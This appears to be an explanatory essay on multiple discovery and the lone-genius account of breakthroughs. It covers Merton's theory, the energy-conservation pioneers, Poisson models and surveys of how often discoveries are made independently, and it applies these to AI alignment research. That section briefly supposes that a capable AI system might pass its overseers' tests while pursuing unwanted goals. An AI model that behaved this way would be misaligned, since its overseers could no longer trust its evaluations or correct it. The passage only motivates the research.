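# Multiple discovery and the lone genius: how conceptual breakthroughs happen and what that means for AI alignment research

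## Two accounts of where conceptual breakthroughs come from

A multiple discovery, or multiple, is a discovery that two or more researchers or groups make independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed the calculus in the later seventeenth century. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each worked out the position of an unseen planet, Neptune. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection, and the Linnean Society of London heard both men's papers on the same day in July 1858. A discovery that only one researcher or group makes is a singleton.

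Such cases bear on the old question of how far the growth of knowledge depends on particular people. According to the lone-genius account, major breakthroughs depend on exceptional individuals. According to the multiple-discovery account, they depend mainly on the state of a field, and somebody will make them once the field has what it needs. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers think the safety of future systems depends on a conceptual breakthrough and want to know how to get one.

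The two accounts differ on the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come without its discoverer if the rest of the field had stayed the same. The delay is long, perhaps endless, on the lone-genius account and a matter of years on the multiple-discovery account. Both are compatible with individual people having the ideas. Nobody can observe the delay directly, because history runs only once. A multiple discovery is the nearest thing to an experiment, since the second discoverer gives some indication of what would have happened without the first.

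### The case for the individual

Albert Einstein is the usual example of a lone genius. In 1905 he published five papers that overturned settled beliefs in several parts of physics. If breakthroughs depended only on the ripeness of the field, about five different people should have made these five. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) gives the standard reply that all of Einstein's discoveries would have been made without him, though they might have taken more time and more people. That is a large concession, because the two sides disagree about how much longer the discoveries would have taken.

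The answer probably differs among Einstein's results. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905. General relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, grew out of an idea he had in 1907, and it is much harder to name someone else who would have had that idea.

Discoveries that other people had already seen and passed over provide a different kind of evidence. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 while working with a Crookes tube, a glass vacuum tube that many physicists were using at the time. Six years earlier, as Ione recounts, two men in Philadelphia had made X-ray pictures and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube, had noticed that photographic plates fogged when they lay near it, and he complained to the manufacturer that the plates were defective. Others had made observations like Alexander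 Fleming's some fifty years before he saw a mold killing bacteria in a dish in 1928, but nothing had come of them until his work on penicillin.

Defenders of the individual conclude that these discoveries depended on someone willing to treat an oddity as a problem, and that such people were scarce. This is persuasive for penicillin, because the opportunity went unused for half a century. The argument is weaker for X-rays. So many laboratories had the apparatus by 1895 that the same strange images would have kept appearing, and it would have taken only one curious physicist to investigate them.

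Conceptual breakthroughs seldom begin with a laboratory accident, so the lone-genius account has to explain them by individual judgment instead, which is arguably its strongest form. Someone must decide that a familiar, vague notion deserves an exact definition, then choose the right definition from many plausible ones. Shared knowledge provides the materials for that choice but doesn't determine it. If such judgment is rare enough, a field can have every necessary piece for decades without anyone putting them together.

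### How the multiple-discovery account arose

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber gave the rival account its first influential modern statement in "The Superorganic" (1917), which treats culture as existing at a level above the individuals who carry it. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions made independently more than once. The sociologist Robert K. Merton then built a theory on such cases. He made the central argument in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), and in "Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science" (1963) he asked why scholars had done so little with it.

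Merton traced the main ingredients of the idea of multiple discovery back to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and found that Thomas Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Einstein, among many others, had all remarked on multiple discoveries since. He enjoyed the fact that the theory was itself a multiple discovery, but it troubled him that each new writer had rediscovered the same facts without developing the idea further.

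A list of 150 multiple discoveries proves that they happen in many fields. It cannot show how common they are, because nobody had made a matching list of discoveries that occurred only once, and it does not explain why they happen. A historian writing in the London Review of Books separates two explanations that lead to the same popular conclusion. The first is that evidence accumulates until competent people can hardly avoid inferring the next step. This may have happened in 1874, when Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff both proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The second is that the surrounding society leads people to the same idea. Darwin and Wallace both grew up in a Britain full of industrial competition, both remembered Thomas Malthus on population at the critical moment, and both lived through the stir over an anonymous book on evolution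 in 1844.

If breakthroughs come from evidence, anyone hoping to predict one should look at what the field knows. If they come from the wider culture, two people may reach the same idea at the same time because they follow the same intellectual fashion, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that the idea is right.

### Merton's argument

Merton thought singletons were the cases that needed explaining, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat multiples as remarkable coincidences. In a 1961 passage quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called singletons the residual cases and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. If a discovery depended on qualities peculiar to one person, someone who had no contact with that person could not make it too. But people do make the same discoveries independently,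 so the source of a discovery must lie largely in what they share, namely their knowledge, methods and sense of which problems are worth attention.

Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, is a useful case for Merton because he left many of his results unpublished and other scientists later made the same discoveries without his help. But a case like this shows by itself only that others eventually made the discoveries, and a defender of the lone genius can accept that if the wait was long.

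Merton held that many discoveries credited to one person are forestalled multiples, which look like singletons because the first discoverer's publication stopped others who were on the way to the same result. Publication also removes the evidence that a rival was close. Natural selection nearly became a forestalled multiple. Darwin had the theory years before Wallace did. If he had published it at once, Wallace would have read it as a young man and never written his own paper, and historians would now see the theory as the work of one incomparable mind.

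This point about the historical record is sound, but it is also where the theory is most vulnerable, because anyone can call any singleton a forestalled multiple. Unless the claim comes with traces of actual rivals, such as notebooks, letters or abandoned drafts, no singleton could count against Merton's thesis, and it becomes an assumption rather than a finding. More recent work has tried to test the thesis on citation records. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found support for its core but disputed Merton's statistical model.

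Merton used scientists' behavior as evidence of rivals who left no trace. Scientists keep early work secret, rush unfinished work into print, and fight bitterly over who was first. They would have little reason to hurry if they thought no one else could make the same discovery. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after curiosity. He and his colleague Elinor Barber also counted more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in questions of priority, though Freud's biographer described him as bored by them. In the days after learning of Wallace's paper, Darwin wrote in a letter that it was "miserable in me to care at all about priority".

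All this shows that scientists expect competition, but it is weaker evidence that the competitors would have succeeded. Merton offered another explanation for the behavior. Science rewards originality above almost everything else, so scientists guard their claims fiercely whether or not anyone else is close to the same discovery. His own figures also make it hard to infer the number of rivals from the frequency of disputes. He and Barber studied 264 multiples closely. Of those from before 1700, 92% led to a strenuous dispute over priority. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 59% in the later nineteenth, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth, when far more people were working in every science. Merton guessed that scientists had grown used to the idea that someone else was likely to make the same discovery.

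Recognition tends to go to scientists who already have it, which distorts the record further. Merton called this the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Ione notes that some historians doubt anyone would have taken Wallace seriously without the support of Darwin, whose standing was far higher. When a well-known and an obscure researcher reach the same result, later generations may remember only one of them and treat a multiple discovery as the work of a lone genius.

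Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem. People who cite him often drop these conditions. Histories of multiples usually omit those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers, of what ability, a given problem requires. A funding agency that pays only one group to work on each problem, to avoid duplication, could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Duplication also helps because scientists often overlook a new result when it first appears, and one that several people announce has a better chance of reaching those who can use it.

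### What is left of genius

Merton thought that multiple discovery was compatible with genius. He thought both sides had pushed a reasonable position too far, one by crediting every basic advance to great individuals and the other by treating those individuals as dispensable. He proposed that one genius is "the functional equivalent" of many other researchers, some more gifted than others. Others would eventually have made each of the genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all.

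Suppose one physicist makes ten discoveries, and for each one a different colleague is three years behind. Without the physicist, no single discovery comes more than three years late, as the multiple-discovery account predicts. But the field has ten delays, and ten capable people have to do work that one person would have done. Merton's evidence was the large number of multiple discoveries that involved scientists of undoubted genius. That record fits his view that a genius does the work of many capable scientists better than it fits the view that a genius makes discoveries no one else could.

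The proposal explains why a great scientist can matter enormously even if others could have made each of that scientist's discoveries. It does not explain how one person comes to make so many, which is Ione's complaint about the whole approach. Conceptual work poses a further difficulty. Adding up delays makes sense when the discoveries are separate, but when the achievement is fitting several ideas together, ten people holding one idea each are not yet equivalent to one person holding ten, because somebody still has to combine them.

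### Why alignment researchers cite these cases

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their builders and users intend. This becomes harder as the systems become more capable, because a system that plans better than its overseers might pass their tests while pursuing something they don't want, and they might be unable to tell.

Deconfusion is research that aims to make a topic clear enough to reason about without constant error. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of alignment. It reflects the view that people still lack precise ways to talk about, for example, what it means for a machine to have a goal or accept correction, and that safety measures built on such loose notions may fail in unforeseen ways.

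Four episodes from the twentieth century serve as models of success. In each, researchers replaced an informal notion with a mathematical definition, known as a formalization, and could then prove things people had previously only argued about. In each, several researchers also reached at least part of the result within a few years of one another.

- Information theory measures the information in a message by how improbable that message was among all those the source might have sent, and sets exact limits on how far anyone can compress messages or send them reliably over a noisy line.
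- Computability theory defines exactly what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and proves that for some well-posed problems no such procedure exists.
- Algorithmic complexity measures how complex a particular string of symbols is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.
- Causal graphs represent causes as arrows between variables, with rules for working out when data can reveal what would happen if someone stepped in and changed one of them.

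People use these four cases to judge whether a field is ready for a breakthrough and whether a small, closed team can make one. A field is ready when the knowledge needed for the breakthrough is already available. If alignment is ready, several researchers should be closing in on the same ideas, and an observer might be able to spot this beforehand. If it is not, more effort aimed directly at the breakthrough may achieve little. MIRI hoped to succeed as a small, closed team when it decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private. On the lone-genius account, such a team mainly needs the right person and enough quiet. On Merton's account, it has cut itself off from much of the exchange that makes discoveries likely, and somebody outside may well make the discovery first.

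## When two researchers count as having made the same discovery

Anyone who counts multiples must first decide whether two people found the same thing, and most disputes over multiples are about that decision. The usual definition requires that the discoverers found the same thing, worked independently, and made their discoveries close together in time. Some writers apply these conditions more strictly than others. Ione asks only for a "similar" theory or invention and says that the discoverers "often" make it simultaneously. Merton also counted cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years before. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, hold that a discovery is simultaneous only if everyone found the same thing at about the same time.

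Each condition can be met to different degrees, so two historians can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about how many people made the discovery. Historians have disagreed in this way about the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but the total in an isolated system stays the same.

### Twelve pioneers of energy conservation

In a 1959 essay, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn presented energy conservation as a simultaneous discovery and credited twelve men with a share in it, most of them active between 1830 and 1850. They had not all said the same thing. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, sets out how Kuhn sorted them:

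- Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced a general principle between 1842 and 1847 and applied it to measured quantities.
- Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn held that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate, and each calculated that rate or an equivalent. They did not extend the idea to other forms of energy.
- Carl Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that could appear as heat, electricity or motion but that nothing could create or destroy. They had no way of measuring it.

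Only four of the twelve came close to the modern principle, and even their versions match loosely. Kragh (2009) remarks in *Conservation and controversy* that only in hindsight can we see that Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing. Colding, a Danish engineer, is even harder to match with the others. He believed that natural forces could not perish because they expressed God's essence, and he counted thinking as work that drew on these forces. He concluded that the supply of heat, electricity and motion must be shrinking as intellectual life grew, a loss that the modern principle does not allow.

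Kuhn was aware of the problem. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) points out that he called the twelve "pioneers" rather than discoverers. Kuhn described the episode as the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which the theory soon came together, and wrote that it was not really a simultaneous discovery of energy conservation.

Critics still thought the label was misleading. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of multiples group unlike inventions under one generic name. In 1970 the historian Yehuda Elkana made a similar objection to Kuhn's case, arguing that the people in it had different problems and solved them differently. In Katzir's summary, a group of English natural philosophers wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another, and ended up showing that heat is a kind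 of motion. A mostly German group asked where animals get their heat and whether anything in nature is conserved, and Helmholtz's work on those questions led to a mathematical law.

If Elkana is right, the explanation of the multiple is in doubt, as well as the count. Kuhn named three things the pioneers shared: a growing stock of processes that turn one force into another, an interest in engines, and a German philosophy of nature that stressed its unity. Katzir reports that later historians rejected two of these. Physicists already knew many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, and no important contributor had a real connection with the German philosophy. Engines mattered a great deal to Joule but not to Helmholtz. If the pioneers had different ideas, we would expect a search for a common cause to produce roughly this result.

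But this objection can be taken too far. If every difference in reasons, notation and examples counts, no two people ever make the same discovery, while a coarse enough description makes nearly every discovery a multiple. The useful level of description depends on what one wants to know. The counterfactual delay depends on how much the field could have done with the second person's version if it had never had the first. An engineer could have used Holtzmann's figure to calculate how much work a quantity of heat was equivalent to, but could not have learned from it that the same accounting applies to a battery or a muscle. Holtzmann is therefore good evidence that someone would have found the exchange rate between heat and work without Joule, but poor evidence about the general principle.

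Historians who chose different levels have counted different numbers of discoverers. According to Kipnis, Norbert Schirra required a numerical relation between forms of energy and so counted only four, while Muriel Guedj added three names to Kuhn's twelve. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper presented in Edinburgh in July 2026, covers twenty.

It can be hard to say what counts as discovering a theory or a substance. Bowler and Morus ask whether anyone can discover a theoretical generalization in the way that William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus. Kuhn's example, in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, is oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and first took it for a different one that he already knew. He later described it as ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed escaped from things as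 they burned. Antoine Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct gas and one of the components of air. Priestley discovered oxygen before Lavoisier if discovering it means collecting it, but not if it means knowing what it is. Kuhn thought that a new sort of fact is not quite a scientific fact until scientists have adjusted their theory to it, so the discovery takes time and has no exact date.

### Patinkin's central-message test

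In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule, that a discovery belongs only to people who made it the central message of their work. Someone who touched on the idea while arguing for something else doesn't count. The rule is meant to keep readers who already know a theory from crediting it to earlier writers who hinted at it but attached no importance to the hint.

Patinkin applied the test to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. He took its central message to be that a fall in output, rather than a change in prices or interest rates, brings saving and investment back into balance, so an economy can settle with many people out of work. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists known as the Stockholm School had published similar ideas a few years earlier. Patinkin rejected both as anticipators because Kalecki was mainly explaining business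 cycles and the Swedes were mainly tracing how an economy moves from one period to the next when people's expectations turn out wrong. Under his test, an apparent multiple with three or more discoverers became a singleton.

*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects to Patinkin's test, citing several German economists who had worked out Keynesian theories and applied them before the *General Theory* appeared. When they read the book, they rejected parts of it, and their own central message differed significantly from Keynes's. Under Patinkin's test, they made a different discovery. Yet their work both anticipated and extended what Keynes wrote, and a historian who follows the test has no reason to study it.

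Patinkin's rule seems reasonable for deciding who deserves credit, but it is too strict for estimating how much later a discovery would otherwise have been made. Governments could have acted on the German proposals whatever their authors thought the main point was. The rule does identify a real difference between Keynes and Kalecki, though. Kalecki had much of the same machinery, and Keynes's contribution was partly to decide which result mattered most, a kind of judgment that is scarce according to the lone-genius account.

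### Degrees of independence

*Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie* (Niehans, 1992) uses multiple discoveries in economic theory as experiments. They can serve this purpose only if the discoverers worked separately, and complete separation is rare.

One of the best examples is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in the general formula for adding the squares, cubes or higher powers of the first n whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, cites two scholars who looked into possible contact between the two mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries to be truly independent. They found this especially striking because the numbers are so specific that no general trend in mathematics made them inevitable.

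Far more often the discoverers have teachers or texts in common. Around 1980 Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman each proved a conjecture that had been open since 1926. Both used the same geometric inequality from the 1930s, and a weaker result published some twenty years before their proofs had suggested the approach. Around 2003 three independent proofs appeared of a theorem about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, and all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman published in 1987. Whitty calls such a precursor an "unlocking idea". The three later authors may never have communicated, and any one of them was dispensable. But a multiple can depend on an earlier singleton, and without Kleidman's classification all three proofs would have had to wait or use another method.

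The common source can also be much vaguer than a text. The Victorian polymath Francis Galton wrote in *English Men of Science* (1874) of "vague and imperfect ideas, which float in conversation and literature" until someone sees them clearly. Such influence leaves few traces, so historians can seldom rule it out.

A researcher who hears a rumor that a result exists learns that the problem can be solved, even without hearing how. In 1609 Galileo heard that a Dutchman had made a device that brought distant objects near, and he soon built a telescope. He had to work out the arrangement of lenses, but he already knew that some arrangement worked, so he didn't risk wasting years on an impossible instrument. In the 1940s the engineer William Tuller knew that Claude Shannon had a theory of communication before he knew its details. In conceptual work, just learning that somebody has found a good definition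 of a vague notion may settle the hardest question, which is whether to look for one at all.

Someone who already knows of a result can't discover it independently, though they may still find a new proof. It is often hard to establish whether the second person knew. For example, a basic theorem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, is named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy, though Évariste Galois had it slightly earlier. Whitty thinks it conceivable that Cauchy knew of Galois's result.

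The energy pioneers fall at several points along this range. Kuhn wrote that of Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz, all but Helmholtz worked "in complete ignorance" of the others. *Kuhn Revisited* finds much more contact among its twenty pioneers. Virtually all had met some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 circulated much more widely than historians had realized. Liebig's muddled critique of the "vital force" that supposedly did work in living bodies set both Mayer and Helmholtz thinking about where organisms get their heat and motion.

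This weakens energy conservation as a textbook example of multiple discovery, but how much depends on when each person learned of the others' work. Kragh found that Colding did not know of Mayer or Joule when he wrote his first paper in 1843. A paper Colding published in 1850 mentions both in footnotes, so the first paper was independent of their work but the later one was not.

### Simultaneous discovery and rediscovery

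Even the time between two discoveries depends on which events one dates. Colding took his idea to his teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, in 1840, and Ørsted advised him to do experiments before announcing anything. Colding submitted the results to the Royal Danish Academy in 1843, and they appeared in print, in Danish, in 1856. Mayer's first paper came out in 1842, so by these dates Colding was two years ahead of him, one year behind or fourteen years behind. Carnot calculated a rate of exchange between heat and work before his death in 1832, but nobody published the calculation until 1878.

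In estimates of the counterfactual delay, the date of the idea shows when someone was able to have it, and the date of publication shows when others could have used it. These dates can be decades apart.

Whitty's examples cover the whole range of gaps. In the late 1920s, Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland found the exact condition under which a network of points and lines can be drawn on a page without any lines crossing. Orrin Frink and Paul Smith found it in the United States at about the same time, and mathematicians in Moscow and Vienna also knew it. After Kuratowski published, only a one-line abstract of Frink and Smith's work appeared, so the case was nearly a forestalled multiple.

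By contrast, Johannes Kepler published a classification of certain tilings, patterns of regular polygons that cover a flat surface, in 1619. Paul Robin, a Frenchman, published it again in 1887, as did the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907.

Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved an important theorem about groups in 1979, but most of it turned out to be in Camille Jordan's treatise of 1870. Long gaps like this are hard to explain by either the state of knowledge or individual genius. The necessary knowledge had existed for more than a century, and if only Jordan had been capable of the proof, two others would hardly have found it in the same year. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that the theorem had little use until mathematicians were completing their classification of the finite simple groups, the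 building blocks of all finite groups. If so, mathematicians had lacked a reason to want the result.

### Four questions for any claimed multiple

Four questions bring out these differences, and one pair of discoverers may do well on some of them and badly on others.

1. **Was the statement the same?** In mathematics a proof can sometimes settle this. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a fast method for one problem in logic would yield fast methods for a vast class of other problems. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found something that Whitty calls "roughly equivalent". Outside mathematics the answer usually rests on a historian's judgment.

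2. **Was it equally general?** Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported in 1954 that the greatest possible flow through a network equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Anton Kotzig, in Bratislava, proved a restricted version independently in his thesis of 1956. Kotzig's thesis is evidence that the restricted theorem was within reach of others, and only a hint that the full one was.

3. **Was it equally well justified?** Srinivasa Ramanujan's first published paper, in 1911, contained a theorem about the Bernoulli numbers that was already known from 1840, but he gave no proof. Colding tried to use this question to win priority over Mayer. He conceded that Mayer had published first, but claimed that his own account was "better founded" because it rested on experiments with friction.

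4. **How independent were the discoverers, and how close in time?** These belong together, because contact can itself bring two discoveries close in time. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved the same theorem in algebra almost simultaneously, but they were at the same institution and in close touch. A gap of a few weeks between two such colleagues is much weaker evidence that others would have found the theorem than a gap of a few years between strangers.

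## How common multiple discovery is and how long a missed discovery waits

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's leave out singletons, so they can't show how common multiples are. Researchers have tried to estimate this by fitting statistical models to the lists and by counting multiples within a body of work that also contains the singletons.

### Discovery as a game of chance

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of the thousand apples on a tree. Some apples end up in several men's hands and others in none. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the men for scientists who make one, so an apple in two men's hands is a multiple discovery.

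The number of hands on each apple closely follows the Poisson distribution, which applies when an event has many chances to happen and a small probability each time. If an apple attracts μ hands on average, the share of apples with exactly k hands is μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. With a thousand men and a thousand apples, μ is 1. Then 37% of apples (1/e) get no hands, another 37% get exactly one, and 26% get two or more. The untouched apples are discoveries nobody makes, so multiples are 26 of every 63 discoveries made, or 42%.

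Merton and Barber's 264 multiples allow a partial check, because they recorded how many discoverers each one had.

| Discoverers | Share of possible discoveries if μ = 1 | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton and Barber's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | – | unknown |
| 1 | 36.8% | – | unknown |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 1 | 11 |

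The match is good for pairs, triplets and quadruplets. Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same distribution to longer lists and inferred that chance could explain much of what others had attributed to the spirit of the age. If the state of a field made each discovery practically inevitable, a typical discovery should have many discoverers. If the average were five, fewer than 1% of possible discoveries would go unmade, about 3% would have a single discoverer, and groups of four or five would be more common than pairs, whereas pairs are by far the most common in the historical lists.

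The top two rows of the table are the weakest. Lists of multiples contain no singletons or missed discoveries, so those shares come entirely from the model. Simonton later simulated several versions of the process. In some, scientists heard about each other's successes and failures, and in others some discoveries were easier than others. All the versions produced the same pattern of pairs, triplets and larger groups, but they gave different numbers for the discoveries nobody made. The 37% figure therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and a good fit to the lists does little to confirm it.

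The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the simple model treats scientists as if they never heard from one another, when in practice news of a discovery stops others from looking for it. They argued that a model in which each discovery makes a repetition less likely fits the historical record better, and that it suits an explanation of multiple discovery based on the state of the field. If they are right, pairs can outnumber larger groups even when a discovery was bound to happen, because the news arrives before a third or fourth person has finished. Those later efforts would be forestalled multiples or unfinished work, which no list includes.

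The simple model also fits the bottom row of the table poorly. It predicts about one multiple with six or more discoverers, but Merton and Barber had eleven. Li and colleagues found the same excess of large multiples in four collections: Merton's cases, 1,434 gathered by Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 from citation records.

Their citation method is open to challenge. It starts from 12,564 influential papers that displaced the work they built on, so that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. If several of these papers displaced the same earlier work, the method counts them as one multiple breakthrough. This is a loose test of whether the discoveries were the same and whether they were made independently. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers alongside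 James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's data.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the method can also miss real multiples. The displacement score runs from −1 to 1, and it can drop sharply if one discoverer cites the other. In November 1974 two teams announced on the same day that they had found a new subatomic particle, the J/psi meson, and their papers cited each other. One of the papers scored −0.64, far below the cutoff of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used, but it would have scored 0.80 without those citations.

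Still, the excess of large multiples also appears in the lists that Merton and Simonton compiled by hand, so it is probably real. It suggests that possible discoveries differ greatly in how many people are in a position to make them, so very few may be close to the average of one discoverer each.

### Counting multiples among all discoveries

Direct counts take a whole population of projects, papers or inventions and measure how many had more than one discoverer. Clancy collects several in *How common is independent discovery?* The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966 whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. 63% said it had happened to them at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance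 over a whole project was about 2.5%. Both answers can be true, because at 2.5% per project, a scientist who takes on 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

Structural biology provides better data, because two teams working on the same protein want the same answer, its three-dimensional shape. Scientists deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, around the time they submit a paper, and it usually stays confidential for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before any of them could see another's result. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on March 27, 2013. A team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical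 one a week later, eleven weeks before the Irvine structure became public.

An earlier version of their study, which Clancy cites, put the share of proteins with multiple discoverers at 2.9%. The 2025 version identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Counting each race as one discovery lowers the share to about 2.5%. Since the archive holds nearly every structure that anyone completes, including those that never reach a journal, these data are the closest thing to a census of discoveries in any field. But they cover only races in which both teams had practically finished, so they leave out any team that learned of a rival's success halfway through its own project or gave up before depositing anything.

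Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to publish first while their own paper was under review. The respondents put the chance at 27%, but the archive suggests it is about 3%. This weakens Merton's inference that scientists hurry because they have unseen rivals, since scientists in this field, at least, greatly overestimate the risk of being beaten at the last minute.

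Other attempts to count multiples in the scientific literature have used rougher signs that two papers contain the same idea. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to papers in that field and then stayed in use. According to Clancy, 3,488 new words appeared again in at least one later year, and 197 of them (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers shared an author, so he thinks 2 to 3% is a more plausible rate of independent discovery.

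Painter and colleagues then examined five words that recurred in every later year: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 counted as independent because they shared no authors and did not cite each other. But these papers often reported different discoveries. The five that introduced "triglyceride" included work on liver disease, on the development of rats' lungs and on the health of Samoans. The papers are evidence that several people can bring a concept into a field at once, which is a much weaker claim than that several people made the same discovery.

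Michaël Bikard, a researcher at the business school INSEAD, identified multiple discoveries by looking at how scientists share out credit. When later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side for the same point, they are treating them as joint sources of one discovery. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he reports that this method found 10,927 such pairs, which he calls idea twins. He rates the pairs by how often authors cite them together, how similar their texts are, how close together they were published, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

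Most of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, the medical database Bikard searched, could never have qualified as twins, because his method needs each twin to have at least five citations and at least three later papers, with full text available, to cite both. Dividing the number of these pairs by all the papers in PubMed gives a rate of about 0.04%, but if only one paper in a hundred could have qualified, the rate would be nearly 4%. The search by Kim and colleagues has a similar limitation. They used citation patterns to pick out likely twins in physics and checked 80 papers with more than 300 citations each. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries and another 30 were the same authors' work spread over several papers. That is a good success rate for a search, but it does not measure how common multiples are in physics.

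Patents seem to show that multiples are extremely rare. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. Even if every decision involved a true multiple, multiples would account for only 0.02% of the applications.

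This is probably much too low. An interference required two people to claim the same invention at nearly the same time and to pursue the dispute, and anyone who found an earlier patent had good reason not to apply. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites evidence that between 90 and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the invention independently. Lawsuits tend to concern patents worth litigating, so this can't be a rate for all inventions either, but it suggests that interferences recorded only a small part of the duplication.

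### Counting rivals to major inventions

Lemley argues that nearly every major technology was invented by two or more teams at about the same time. He supports this with histories of well-known inventions such as the steamboat, citing a study of its eight rival inventors. He adds that the exceptions often come from an accident or an error in an experiment. But choosing famous examples one at a time can easily favor inventions that have famous rivals.

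Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, reduced this problem by starting from a list that other people had made for a different purpose. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked each for independent efforts. He used three grades of multiple:

- More than one person described the basic idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, long before Bell Labs made one, though the materials of the time would almost certainly have prevented him from building it.
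- More than one person made a serious effort to create the invention. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did successfully.
- More than one person succeeded or came close. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the 1930s.

Potter found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of the inventions (55%), and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The rates showed no clear change over the period and were similar for chemical, mechanical, electrical and other inventions.

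The lower figure is the better guide to whether a field would soon have had a working version without its inventor. An idea on paper, like Lilienfeld's, mainly shows that the concept was not the obstacle. Both figures depend on Potter's judgment of which efforts were independent. He excluded Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber because Hancock had apparently studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's product, but he generally accepted historians' judgment when they called two efforts independent. Historians also search for forerunners of famous inventions, so Potter could find rivals to a famous invention that nobody would have recorded for a minor one.

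### Why the rates are so far apart

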